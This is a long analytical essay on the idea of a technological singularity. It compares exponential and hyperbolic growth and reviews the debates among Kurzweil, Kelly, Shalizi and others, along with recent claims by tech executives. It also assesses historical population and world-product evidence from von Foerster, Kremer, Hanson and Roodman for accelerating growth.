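An exponential curve has no special point. At 2 per cent a year a quantity doubles every 35 years, so on a graph that ends in 1900, half of the height comes from the last 35 years and the line seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge. If the graph is extended to 2000, the line seems to shoot upwards there instead, and everything up to 1900 shrinks to about a seventh of the height. The opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* places the present near the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but the position of the knee depends on the choice of axes.

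Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, turned this into an objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his website The Technium. He criticized a chart by Kurzweil on which the gaps between major events in the history of life and technology shrink along a straight line. Kurzweil had stopped the line some thirty years short of the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the chart implied that the singularity was already happening. Kelly argued that Benjamin Franklin (who in fact died in 1790) could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity then. On this view the singularity is "a traveling mirage that moves along with us".

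Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called Drum's extension invalid because the chart's time axis is logarithmic and counts backwards from the present. He conceded that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but said a smooth curve can still have sudden consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, went from 10,000 computers to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network later went from 10 million to 20 million, the curve looked the same but the world changed. This is a good answer to Kelly, though it makes the later doubling special because of the number of people it affected, not because of the curve's shape.

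Kelly's argument holds for exponential growth but not for hyperbolic growth. In the economy with b = 1, an economist who repeats the calculation 25 years from now will find a growth rate of 4 per cent and 25 years remaining until the singularity. Both calculations give the same date, so the singularity is not a mirage.

The chart they were arguing about is closer to a hyperbola than to an exponential. If each gap between events is proportional to the time left before some date, the events pile up without limit at that date, and a chart that counts back from the present puts that date at the present. Suppose the events were converging on the year 2000. Someone who counted back from 1800 would have seen the line flatten as it neared 1800, because the gaps would still have been too long. To get a straight line, they would have had to add extra recent events. It is easy to do this without noticing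 because, as Sandberg points out, we have more data about recent times and recent events seem more dramatic.

### Why a real quantity must leave the curve

A hyperbola reaches infinity on a specific date, but no real economy can follow it that far. With b = 1 and growth starting at 2 per cent a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. After twenty doublings, the economy is about a million times its present size, the date is 25 minutes away, and the next doubling must take twelve and a half minutes. But wheat needs months to ripen, and a factory needs weeks to make a chip. Any production step with a minimum duration will stop the economy from following the curve, probably long before those last minutes.

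Exponential growth cannot last for ever either. Sandberg notes that even if people colonised space at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes. Hyperbolic growth differs in that it would reach infinity at a finite date.

Some economists therefore reject in advance any equation that produces infinite knowledge by a finite date. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, because a model doesn't need to hold for all time. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, but engineers still use it to plan spacecraft flights, where the distance is never zero. Similarly, a hyperbola could describe growth well for centuries and then fail.

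In a model of city growth that Sandberg summarises, larger cities produce more wealth and more inventions per person, so their growth speeds up towards infinity. The researchers who built the model expected a growing city to run short of resources before reaching that point, and then to collapse unless an innovation eased the shortage and restarted the growth. Each restart begins with a larger city, so the next innovation has to come sooner. The date at which such a model reaches infinity is the latest time by which the present pattern must end, and the pattern could end in a slowdown, as hyperbolic growth in world population did around 1970.

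So the claim that output will be infinite in 2076 is false but coherent, since its meaning is clear enough. Sandberg found few people, if any, who believe it. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued against it in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, saying that almost nothing grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that human output had done so over the long run. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise for ever, but asked whether they might still reach 10 or 100 per cent a year, which he thought most people would count as a singularity. His version does not require infinite output, and a statistical office could test it.

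Eden suggested another way a measure could fail. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so it would have no meaning for a mind far above all of them. This limit of the test would not make the mind any less intelligent, just as an elephant is no lighter because a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms cannot weigh it.

### A limit to prediction

Kurzweil told Kelly that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no light escapes, and that infinity had never been the point. He wrote that an outside observer can hardly see past the horizon but can still reason about what lies beyond it. This changes the subject from the growth of technology to the people trying to foresee it, and whether they fail depends on who they are and what they want to know.

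Astronomers can already calculate the eclipses of 2099, and the arrival of superhuman minds would probably not make those predictions wrong. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim of the event-horizon school with the chess computer Deep Blue, saying that a person would have to play as well as it did to know where it would move. That is right about the moves, but a beginner playing a modern chess program can still be almost certain of losing.

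Vinge relied on the same distinction, perhaps without meaning to. He wrote that the models people use would fail, yet he also predicted that the human era would end, and guessed that the new world would still have a use for minds of roughly human ability, some so one-sided that people today would put them in a mental hospital. He could not have made these predictions if the future after the singularity were absolutely unpredictable. He needs only the weaker claim that people could foresee much less about politics, science and daily life than they can now.

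The same event can also be foreseeable to one person but not to another. In 1518 no adviser in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, could have foreseen that a Spanish-led army would take the city three years later. A settler in Cuba who had seen the Spaniards conquer that island would have been less surprised. The Aztecs' models of the world failed almost completely, and industry played no part in that failure, so limits to prediction are not unique to industrial societies.

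Such a limit need not mark a date, because it can move forward with the forecaster, as the horizon moves with a sailor. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until, after about two weeks, a forecast is little better than the average for the season, but a forecast made tomorrow will reach one day further. Similarly, if people can foresee society only thirty years ahead, the limit was thirty years away in 1950 and is thirty years away now, so nobody will ever reach it.

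A limit on foresight points to a date only if people can see less and less far ahead. If they could see fifty years ahead in 1950 and thirty in 1990, they would be losing half a year of foresight every year, and at that rate would have none left in 2050. Vinge described something similar among science-fiction writers. They had once set their fantasies millions of years in the future, but later, he wrote, they felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting nearer. Even stories about travel between the planets now seemed to belong beyond it.

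Vinge's evidence concerns what writers felt able to imagine, not what they could foresee. *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)* (2018), an essay by a computer scientist, compares older fiction with what actually happened. Michael Moorcock's trilogy *The Dancers at the End of Time*, first published complete in 1976, is about people millions of years from now who can do almost anything. Yet to see the other side of the planet, they have to create a plane or a flying train and go there, because Moorcock had not thought of anything like the internet. The essay concludes that no forecast or story more than two or three decades old portrays the present accurately in most respects. If so, writers in 1950 may never have been able to see fifty years ahead, and the wall Vinge noticed may always have been there.

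The same essay warns against confusing uncertainty with discontinuity. If the singularity happened overnight, most people would still wake up the next morning in a world that had carried on. Elias adds, in a Substack essay, that people have to discard models much more often than they meet singularities. Scientists discard a model whenever another predicts better or explains the same facts more simply. So the prediction version has a consistent meaning once its proponent specifies who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. To give it a date, the proponent would also have to show that foresight is shrinking towards nothing, and nobody seems to have measured that.

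### A break in human affairs

Von Neumann's remark was about human affairs that could not continue as before, not about infinity or forecasting. Elias asks how anyone would decide whether they had continued. About a third of British workers farmed in 1800 and fewer than one in ten did by 1911, a large break in how people lived. Over the same period Britain kept its monarchy, Parliament and established Church. The claim can be tested only if its author specifies which affairs will end.

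The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew up a specification and concluded that the event was already over. Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, identified the singularity with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and dated its end to the close of 1918. He introduced this as a "semi-crank pet notion", but the checklist behind it is serious:

- Technology grew exponentially, and even geniuses could not predict its long-term course.
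- Human life changed profoundly, including its ecology, its social organisation and the way people thought.
- Ancient constraints of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced the fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems for processing information and controlling behaviour came into being.
- Those systems kept drawing more of the world into themselves.

Some of these are easy to support. News took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamer until 1866, when engineers laid a lasting telegraph cable that carried it in minutes. Fusion with machines is harder to find in a cotton mill, because the workers left their machines at the end of the day. But Shalizi requires only that people embraced the idea, and the Italian Futurists, a movement of artists and writers who celebrated the machine, had done so before the First World War.

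The inhuman systems are Shalizi's most original item, by which he means markets and modern bureaucracies, public or private. He counts them because they calculate without pause, coordinate people over great distances and disregard the individuals who make them up. In the 1880s the price of wheat in Liverpool responded to harvests in Dakota, Russia and the Punjab, though no merchant knew all the facts behind it. A clerk in a ministry applied a rule he had not written to a person he had never met, and if he resigned, another clerk took over the file. Shalizi writes that such systems are not intelligent in the way that people experience intelligence. He apologises even for the word "drive", which he chose because "purpose" would have made them sound too human.

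Vinge's singularity requires minds greater than human, and factories did not produce any. A steam hammer is stronger than any smith, but it cannot design a better steam hammer. A reader of the magazine The New Atlantis made this objection to Shalizi by quoting Vinge.

Vinge's essay makes the reply less decisive than it looks. One of his routes to the singularity was a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, and he already saw something like a group mind in Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. If people and machines together can form a superhuman mind, it is not absurd to ask whether people and filing cabinets can too. The best answer is Vinge's distinction between a mind that is only faster than a human one and a mind that is better. He doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog time.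 An industrial company could get through a great deal of human thinking by putting a thousand engineers on one problem, but every idea still came from an engineer. A market could move grain better than any planner, but designing an engine still required paying someone who knew how. Shalizi's systems therefore fail Good's standard for an ultraintelligent machine.

They may meet von Neumann's looser standard. The New Atlantis blogger who answered Shalizi objected instead that a singularity that people can miss, or argue about afterwards, cannot be the one its worshippers hope for. That may be true, but Kelly argued that people inside a great transition never notice it as a break. He gave the origin of language as an example, imagining cavemen who dismiss one of their own when he announces that they are talking. If Kelly is right, a test that requires everyone to notice would exclude the largest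 changes in human history.

The British philosopher Nick Land put the start of the process earlier than Shalizi did and denied that it had ended. In his 1994 essay *Meltdown*, he wrote that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the earth, beginning when Renaissance methods of calculation and ocean navigation became tied to commerce. Land thought the runaway process was capitalism. Owners invest profits in machines, the machines bring in more profits, and competitors who do not reinvest go out of business. On this view, capital has been doing something like thinking all along, and artificial intelligence is a late stage of the process.

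The feedback loop Land describes is real, but commerce alone has not always produced runaway growth. In the seventeenth century the Dutch had a stock exchange, a giant trading company and the highest incomes in Europe, and then their growth slowed for more than a century. Land could answer that the process is larger than any one country and that Dutch investors moved much of their money to London. That answer makes his claim hard to test, because any local failure then counts as a move to somewhere else. He also treats capital as having aims of its own, a habit that Leo Marx criticised in talk about technology and that Shalizi was careful to avoid.

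These two readings have opposite effects on the historical objection. If Land is right, the singularity depends on capitalism, and a merchant society could enter it before it had any factories. If "the singularity" is just another name for the industrial revolution, it makes no sense outside industrial society, but the critics are right only by definition. A more useful reading would specify a break that did not already have a name.

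### How people use the word now

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that he was near the singularity but unsure which side of it he was on, according to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat. That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he announced that humanity was past the event horizon and that the "takeoff" had started. The phrase "event horizon" comes from the prediction version, but Altman still made several predictions. He expected systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots doing useful work in the physical world in 2027, and he thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

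Altman also described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is almost exactly Kelly's objection, but Altman offered it as a description of the singularity. A smooth exponential has no horizon to pass, so the two halves of his essay are inconsistent. The change he described in detail is an acceleration whose effects amount to a break only when people look back after some decades.

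Fortune (2025) took Altman's event horizon to be the moment when AI begins to improve itself, which is closer to Good's intelligence explosion. Altman had been more cautious: he called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code without help.

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, declared in January that 2026 was the year of the singularity. According to Kikar HaShabbat, he was responding to David Holz, founder of the image generator Midjourney, who had said that AI coding tools let him finish more projects over one holiday than in the previous decade. Holz's claim is striking, but it describes one person's experience, and it is again about acceleration.

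After Altman said in July 2026 that people were already living in the singularity, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives making such claims had defined it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus tried several definitions and found that none fitted. People had not merged with computers, they could still look ahead, and they could still switch the machines off. He added that some large employers were hiring again after holding back because they expected AI to do the work. The hiring is reasonable evidence against the claim that working life has already broken with its past, though it is only weak evidence against the technology growing fast.

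If a second-hand report is accurate, Musk used the word "singularity" in two senses in posts of 22 November 2026. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, reproduces a news item about them. In one, Musk welcomed his readers to the singularity because a new version of Tesla's driving software was supposedly 25 times safer. A safer car involves no infinite quantity, no failure of prediction and no obvious break in human affairs. In the other, he said that unequivocal superintelligence had arrived, which is Vinge's meaning and would be such a break if it were true.

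AI safety researchers, by contrast, no longer use the term "singularity" much, according to the introductory website AISafety.info, which adds that writers have used it inconsistently. Elias would replace the term with a test, which is to ask what would happen if every human disappeared tonight. At present, the data centres would rust, the factories would stop, and the driverless taxis would run down their batteries. If machines could one day keep themselves running and go on improving without us, that change would be unprecedented, and it would not matter much whether anyone had predicted it.

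## Measuring growth before industry

Anyone who claims that technical change has been speeding up since the Stone Age needs to count something that already existed then. The claim therefore depends on the second of the four assumptions, that one scale can measure growth through all of history. The four main measures writers have tried are coal, lists of milestones, population, and the value of what people produce.

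### Coal and milestones

Henry Adams had fairly good data for a short period. In 1904 he wrote that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He meant useful power, and he estimated that a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings multiply a quantity by 64, so by his figures the tonnage had grown only 16 to 21 times, doubling every fourteen or fifteen years. The rest of the increase in power came from better engines, and physics limits how much engines can improve. He had no such series for earlier centuries, and he conceded that progress before about 1400 was hardly measurable.

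In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams used a formula instead of coal: each phase of human thought would last the square root of the number of years in the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so an electric phase would take about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase about four, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. He got his latest date, 2025, by assuming that the mechanical phase would last until 2000.

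Adams's rule, that each phase lasts the square root of the previous one, is incoherent because its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years are also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 months is 60 months, or five years. Adams could have repaired the rule by making each phase a fixed fraction of the last, which works in any unit, but then he would have had to justify the fraction.

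Kurzweil counted events, and his chart of the shrinking gaps between them combines fifteen lists of turning points from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Its labels show how much depends on the choice of items. The computer and the personal computer count as two events, while the telephone, electricity and radio together count as one. Many of the older entries are the ever smaller groups of animals to which humans belong, from mammals to primates, apes and the genus *Homo*. A botanist who traced the ancestry of the oak in the same way would also tend to find the gaps getting shorter towards the present.

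Kurzweil can fairly answer a charge of cherry-picking by saying that he didn't choose the items and that fifteen lists by different people gave much the same line. That agreement is weaker as evidence about history, because nearly all the compilers lived in the same century and had read many of the same books.

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled one of the fifteen lists himself, but in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he argued that natural growth follows S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off. He calculated that if Kurzweil's exponential were real, 2025 alone would contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century. Kurzweil had already accepted that individual technologies level off but, as Fisher and Severini explain, he claimed that each new one starts a steeper S-curve, so that the whole series keeps rising exponentially. That can happen, but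 the series may also be one large S-curve, and the early part of a curve gives almost no information about its ceiling. When an S-curve has reached 5 per cent of its final height, its growth rate is only 5 per cent below that of a true exponential.

This can easily mislead critics too. Modis, for example, said that the internet had already stopped growing, at least for the time being, but the number of users has since more than doubled.

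### World population

People are easier to count than milestones. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. They had fitted it to 24 historical estimates, according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), and it reads

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

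The population formula reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, the anniversary of von Foerster's birth. He and his colleagues did not expect an infinite number of people. They meant the date as a joke, but also to show that growth of this kind had to stop.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) reconstructs their reasoning about how people affect one another. If two separate populations each grow at 1 per cent a year, their total also grows at 1 per cent, so exponential growth needs no contact between them. But people compete for land and copy one another's inventions, and they do more of both in a larger population. If copying matters more than competition, the growth rate rises with the number of people, which makes growth hyperbolic.

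For 2020 the formula has 6.87 years left. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives about 6.74, and dividing 179 billion by 6.74 gives a population of 26.6 billion. The real population was under 8 billion. We can compare growth rates as well as totals, because the formula's percentage growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years left.

| Year | Population by formula | Actual population | Growth rate by formula | Actual growth rate |
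|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The table helps explain why authors disagree about when the formula failed. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the departure within a few years of 1960, while others put it in the late 1970s or after 2000. The actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s and then fell, though under the formula it should have kept rising. But the actual total was above the formula's prediction in 1970 and stayed above it until the mid-1990s, so anyone looking only at totals could have thought the forecast was doing well for more than thirty years.

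Von Foerster's projection failed because people had fewer children. According to United Nations figures that Roodman cites, women had about five children each in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Limits such as famine or crowding, which von Foerster's critics expected, played little part.

Defenders of the hyperbolic curve have refitted it, and *Hominid evolution* (2010) claims a fairly good fit from palaeolithic times to 2000, with infinity in about 2040. But in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) found that von Foerster's kind of hyperbola, with infinity in 2030, fits only from about 1700 to 2000. In his analysis, population grew exponentially until about 3000 BC, then slightly faster than exponentially until about 1700. The number of people added each year roughly quadrupled around 1700, and Yakovenko attributes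 the change to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels.

If he is right, von Foerster's curve depends on industry. But his own slower curve for the previous five thousand years also accelerates, and would reach infinity in the year 3130. His own forecast has not done well either. He expected population to peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, but the United Nations estimates that it had already reached that number in 2025 and was still rising.

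### World product

Many forecasters prefer to measure output rather than population, because output should also rise when people become richer. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services produced in a country in a year. World product is the total for all countries.

Governments developed this measure for two emergencies. In 1934 the economist Simon Kuznets reported to the United States Senate that national income had roughly halved since 1929, which gave Congress its first clear picture of the Depression. He warned that one can infer little about a nation's welfare from such a figure. During the Second World War, British and American officials needed to know how many tanks and aircraft their economies could produce without causing shortages or inflation. Economists such as James Meade and Richard Stone in London drew up accounts that counted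 government purchases, including weapons, as part of output. These economists were all describing countries where firms sold most goods for money and kept records of the sales.

In the 1940s, Phyllis Deane tried to draw up national accounts for Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland, now Zambia and Malawi, where villagers made much of what they used and sold little of it. She saw no good reason to count a family's grain and ignore the women's work of gathering firewood, cooking and brewing beer. The international accounting rules of 1953 still excluded cooking, though they counted the grain.

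The difficulty is worse for foragers. To value a year's output in dollars, an economist has to decide whether making a basket or telling children where to find water is production, and then find a price for honey that nobody sold. In practice, economists avoid these questions by assuming an income. Roodman assigns everyone alive in 10,000 BC and earlier a subsistence income of $400 a year. With four million people alive in 10,000 BC, world product was $1.6 billion. In his sources, the population in 1500 is about 425 million and the average income is $566. Over those 11,500 years, population rises more than a hundredfold and income per person rises by two-fifths, so nearly all the growth in the series comes from population.

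The small part of the data that comes from before industry is very uncertain. In 1998 the economist Brad De Long published a world-product series going back a million years, in which he inferred early incomes from how fast population was growing. He estimated that average income rose from 404 dollars to 494 between AD 1 and 1000, but the historian of growth Angus Maddison later estimated that it fell slightly, from 467 to 453. Roodman fills the gaps between Maddison's dates by assuming that income rises and falls with population, so his series shows income falling slightly across the Black Death, even though survivors in Europe probably became richer.

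The economist Hanson (1998) gives defenders a reasonable answer in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He points out that for most of history new abilities led mainly to more people, because families grew until income was back near subsistence. He therefore measures world product as the number of people it could support at that level. This makes the unit meaningful for foragers and peasants, but it also means that world product before about 1500 is not independent evidence of acceleration, since it is nearly the same as the population series.

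Modern GDP is measured far better, but it does not show the acceleration that Kurzweil expected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* compared his forecasts with the record and found that American output grew by more than 3.5 per cent only in 2004 and 2021, and it attributed both to the ordinary business cycle. Kurzweil usually replies that GDP misses much of the benefit of digital products, many of which are free. He may well be right, but that would also be a reason to distrust long GDP series in general.

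### One curve or several

The economist Michael Kremer made the best-known attempt to test an accelerating trend statistically. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he assembled population figures from one million BC to 1990 and found that the growth rate rose with the number of people, as it should if more people have more ideas. In the equation for hyperbolic growth, an exponent *b* of zero would mean a constant growth rate. Kremer estimated *b* at 1.03 and 1.22, depending on the specification.

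He also used a test that did not need a long time series. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off several populations from one another. If larger populations innovate faster, the largest landmass should have become the most densely settled. As he expected, Europe, Asia and Africa together were the most densely settled in 1500, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, the inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. This is suggestive, but there are only five cases, and they differ in climate and native plants and animals as well as size.

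Hanson tried a different shape. He fitted world product since two million BC with three exponentials that take over from one another.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Hanson's three-mode model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best single hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004. Part of this advantage comes from having more parameters to adjust. The three-mode model has eight, as does a sum of four exponentials that Hanson also tried, while a hyperbola has two or three.

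His preferred model also fits recent growth poorly. It implies that in 2020 the old and new parts of the economy were equal in size, with one growing at 11 per cent a year and the other hardly at all, so the whole should have grown at about 5.5 per cent. By Roodman's figures, world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6 per cent a year.

Roodman improved on Kremer's statistics. Kremer treated each departure from the curve as an isolated error, but a plague that delays an invention also delays everything that depends on it. Roodman's model applies a random shock at every moment and carries its effects forward, producing a range of possible histories. Fitted to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019, it gives an exponent of 0.55 and a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions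 based on the previous figure.

He acknowledges that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicts, and that growth since 1960 has been slower. Ignoring the shocks, the formula for the time left is 1/(*b* × *g*), where *b* is the exponent and *g* is the growth rate. With an exponent of 0.55 and 28 years to go, the world economy should have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019, nearly twice the actual rate.

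Other versions of the model do worse. With a starting date of a million years ago, Roodman's model gave a 98 per cent chance that the economy would never take off. When he fitted it to income per person, income became infinite by 6600 BC in the typical simulated history. When he used De Long's figures only up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2022.

Roodman takes the infinity only as a sign that the model leaves something out. When he added natural resources that production uses up, output in the model shot up and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the economy may be much less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

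The shapes imply different futures. If growth has followed a single hyperbola, acceleration is normal, the slow growth since 1960 is a lull, and the date of the next surge depends on the size of the economy today. If growth has followed a few exponentials in turn, steady growth is normal and the economy changes speed only at rare breaks, so current growth gives almost no warning of the next one. Hanson extrapolated from two or three earlier breaks and guessed that the next might come within a century and bring a doubling time of one to three weeks. A later version of his paper shortened the doubling time to days. A third possibility is that the industrial revolution was a one-time change of state, in which case the past contains no trend towards a singularity.

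### How little the early figures can decide

To choose between these shapes, we need to know whether growth was already speeding up before industry. The usual source is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, on which Kremer, Roodman and Maddison all relied. It gives a world population of about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. The answer depends on the AD 1 figure, so the table replaces that figure with two other published estimates and keeps the other two the same.

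| People alive in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million (Maddison) | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 300 million (United Nations) | 0.043% | 0.023% |

Growth speeds up under the first estimate, stays constant for 11,500 years under the second, and slows by almost half under the third. Nobody took a census of the world in AD 1, so we cannot tell from the evidence which estimate is right.

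In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, the economic historian Guinnane (2021) examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their figures. They defended their low total for AD 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. For Burma, their only sources were a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet their figures go back to 400 BC. For about a third of countries, they assumed exactly the same growth between AD 1 and 1000. They also often estimated a place's population from what they supposed its economy could feed, so an economist who uses the numbers to measure economic growth is partly measuring their assumptions. They conceded that they had occasionally pulled figures out of the sky.

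Roodman notes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30 per cent, but also that their compilers copied from one another. The table shows that a difference of 30 or 40 per cent is enough to remove the acceleration. Roodman tested his result by raising or lowering all the figures together, with the largest changes to the oldest, and the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a shared bias would matter little, but it does not rule out the effect of a large error in one century. In the defenders' favour, McEvedy and Jones were aiming at steady growth before the late Middle Ages, so their guesses could have hidden an early acceleration as easily as created one.

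In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the evidence for acceleration since the start of farming and found very little. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When he fitted Kremer's equation to only the data before 1700, the exponent came out between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes zero. He also looked at counts of radiocarbon dates, which some archaeologists use to roughly estimate a region's population. These tend to show separate bursts of growth, which the archaeologists link to the start of intensive farming in each place. He thought the evidence fit a single change in the growth rate around the industrial revolution at least as well as it fit hyperbolic growth.

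The longest reply came in the comments from someone Garfinkel calls Paul, apparently the Paul Christiano who also replied to Felten. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were probably too unreliable to use. But he argued that removing bad data leaves the question open, and that a single accelerating curve is a simpler hypothesis than several separate curves. A single curve also fits the period since 1500, where the data are better and growth clearly accelerated. Garfinkel answered that data from those centuries cannot distinguish the two views, because everyone agrees that growth rose then and the dispute is about whether it was already rising before 1500.

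Roodman added in the same discussion that the test should be whether the exponent is above zero, not whether it is 1, and Garfinkel agreed. The range from −0.2 to 0.5 therefore refutes neither side. Roodman also observed that Hanson's modes, if they continue, would have much the same result as hyperbolic growth, since a mode that doubles the economy in days could be followed by one that doubles it in seconds. Garfinkel granted that two past jumps are some reason to expect a third, and put the chance above one half on that reasoning alone. He and Roodman disagree more about the early data than about whether to be prepared.

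### What people and energy can show

Population growth must have sped up at some point since farming began, even if the estimate of the starting population is wrong by a factor of ten. At 1 per cent a year, roughly today's rate, a starting population of 4 million would reach 8 billion in about 760 years. People have farmed for more than eleven thousand years, so for nearly all of that time the population must have grown far more slowly than it does now. These figures cannot show whether growth sped up gradually over millennia or mostly in the last few centuries.

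Energy use provides little independent check on growth before coal. Foragers and peasants got nearly all their energy from food, firewood and animals, and historians estimate the total by multiplying a guess per person by the number of people. The records are much better where coal replaced wood. In England and Wales, energy use per person rose about fivefold between the 1560s and the 1850s, and coal's share of it went from about a tenth to more than nine-tenths. Atmospheric carbon dioxide is a physical trace of the same change, and Yakovenko found that it rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. This is good evidence of an acceleration during the period when people were turning to fossil fuels.

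Growth in both measures has since slowed. The growth rate of world population has halved since the late 1960s. World energy use grew about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and less than 2 per cent a year in the 2010s. These two series alone give no reason to project growth to infinity.

Defenders of the singularity can object that neither series measures whether ideas have improved. A 9-watt LED lamp gives about as much light as a 60-watt incandescent bulb, so a household that replaces its bulbs has better technology and uses less energy. This is a good reason to look for a direct measure of ideas, but the usual candidates, patents and scientific papers, did not exist in the Stone Age.

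## Why knowledge began to feed its own growth

Nobody can count the ideas people had in the Stone Age, so economists who study growth over thousands of years infer them from models. They specify how ideas, people and output might affect one another, then compare the results with what historians know about population and income. In most of these models, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people, who produce still more ideas. This feedback loop is the simplest form of the assumption that improvement leads to further improvement.

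### The loop, step by step

Any number of people can use an idea at once, which is why economists call ideas nonrival. A farmer who lends her neighbour a plough cannot plough that day, but if she shows him how to rotate his crops, both of them can do it. When a population doubles, it needs twice as many ploughs, but it doesn't have to discover crop rotation again.

A standard equation for the growth of ideas is

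dA/dt = δ·L·A^φ

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, *L* is the number of people looking for new ones, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent φ measures how far past ideas help. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make later ones easier, as calculus did for physics. If it is below zero, people have already found the easy ideas and the rest take more work. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas:

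growth rate = δ·L / A^(1−φ)

Suppose φ is 0.5, so that the growth rate is δ·L/√A. What happens as ideas accumulate then depends on *L*:

- If the number of inventors stays fixed, a fourfold rise in *A* doubles √A and halves the growth rate, say from 2 per cent a year to 1.
- If the number of inventors rises in proportion to *A*, a fourfold rise in *A* multiplies *L* by four and √A by only two. The growth rate doubles, from 2 per cent to 4.

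Past ideas help equally in both cases, which differ only in whether progress brings more people to work on it. When it does, dA/dt is proportional to A^1.5. This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent *b* of 0.5, and if it started at 2 per cent a year, it would reach infinity in 100 years.

The economist Charles Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, built this loop into a model of the world since 25,000 BC. He added two obstacles. Inventors duplicate one another's work, so twice as many of them find only about 1.7 times as many new ideas. Land is also fixed, so each extra farmer adds less to the harvest than the last. With his figures, doubling the stock of ideas lets the population grow eightfold before income per person falls back to its starting level. In his simulation, ideas roughly quadruple between 25,000 BC and AD 1 and the population rises fiftyfold, while consumption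 per person rises only from $270 a year to $298.

The loop continues despite both obstacles. His values imply that each doubling of the population multiplies its growth rate by about 1.5, as long as people live near subsistence.

### How falling birth rates broke the loop

The last step of the loop, in which more output leads to more people, no longer works in rich countries. South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and about 0.7 in 2023, though income per person had risen more than tenfold.

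Jones explains the change with a model in which people divide their hours between earning and raising children. When they are very poor, a higher wage lets them feed more children, and fewer people die. When they are richer, each hour spent on a child costs more in lost earnings, so they choose to have fewer. Population growth therefore rises with income at first and later falls. Jones fitted this curve to seven rough figures for death rates, some of them guesses, and six for population growth, three of them guesses. The model explains why births fall better than it predicts when they fall. It put the peak of world population growth at about 2025, some sixty years late, and it has the population levelling off at more than 25 billion, while the United Nations expects a peak of about 10 billion.

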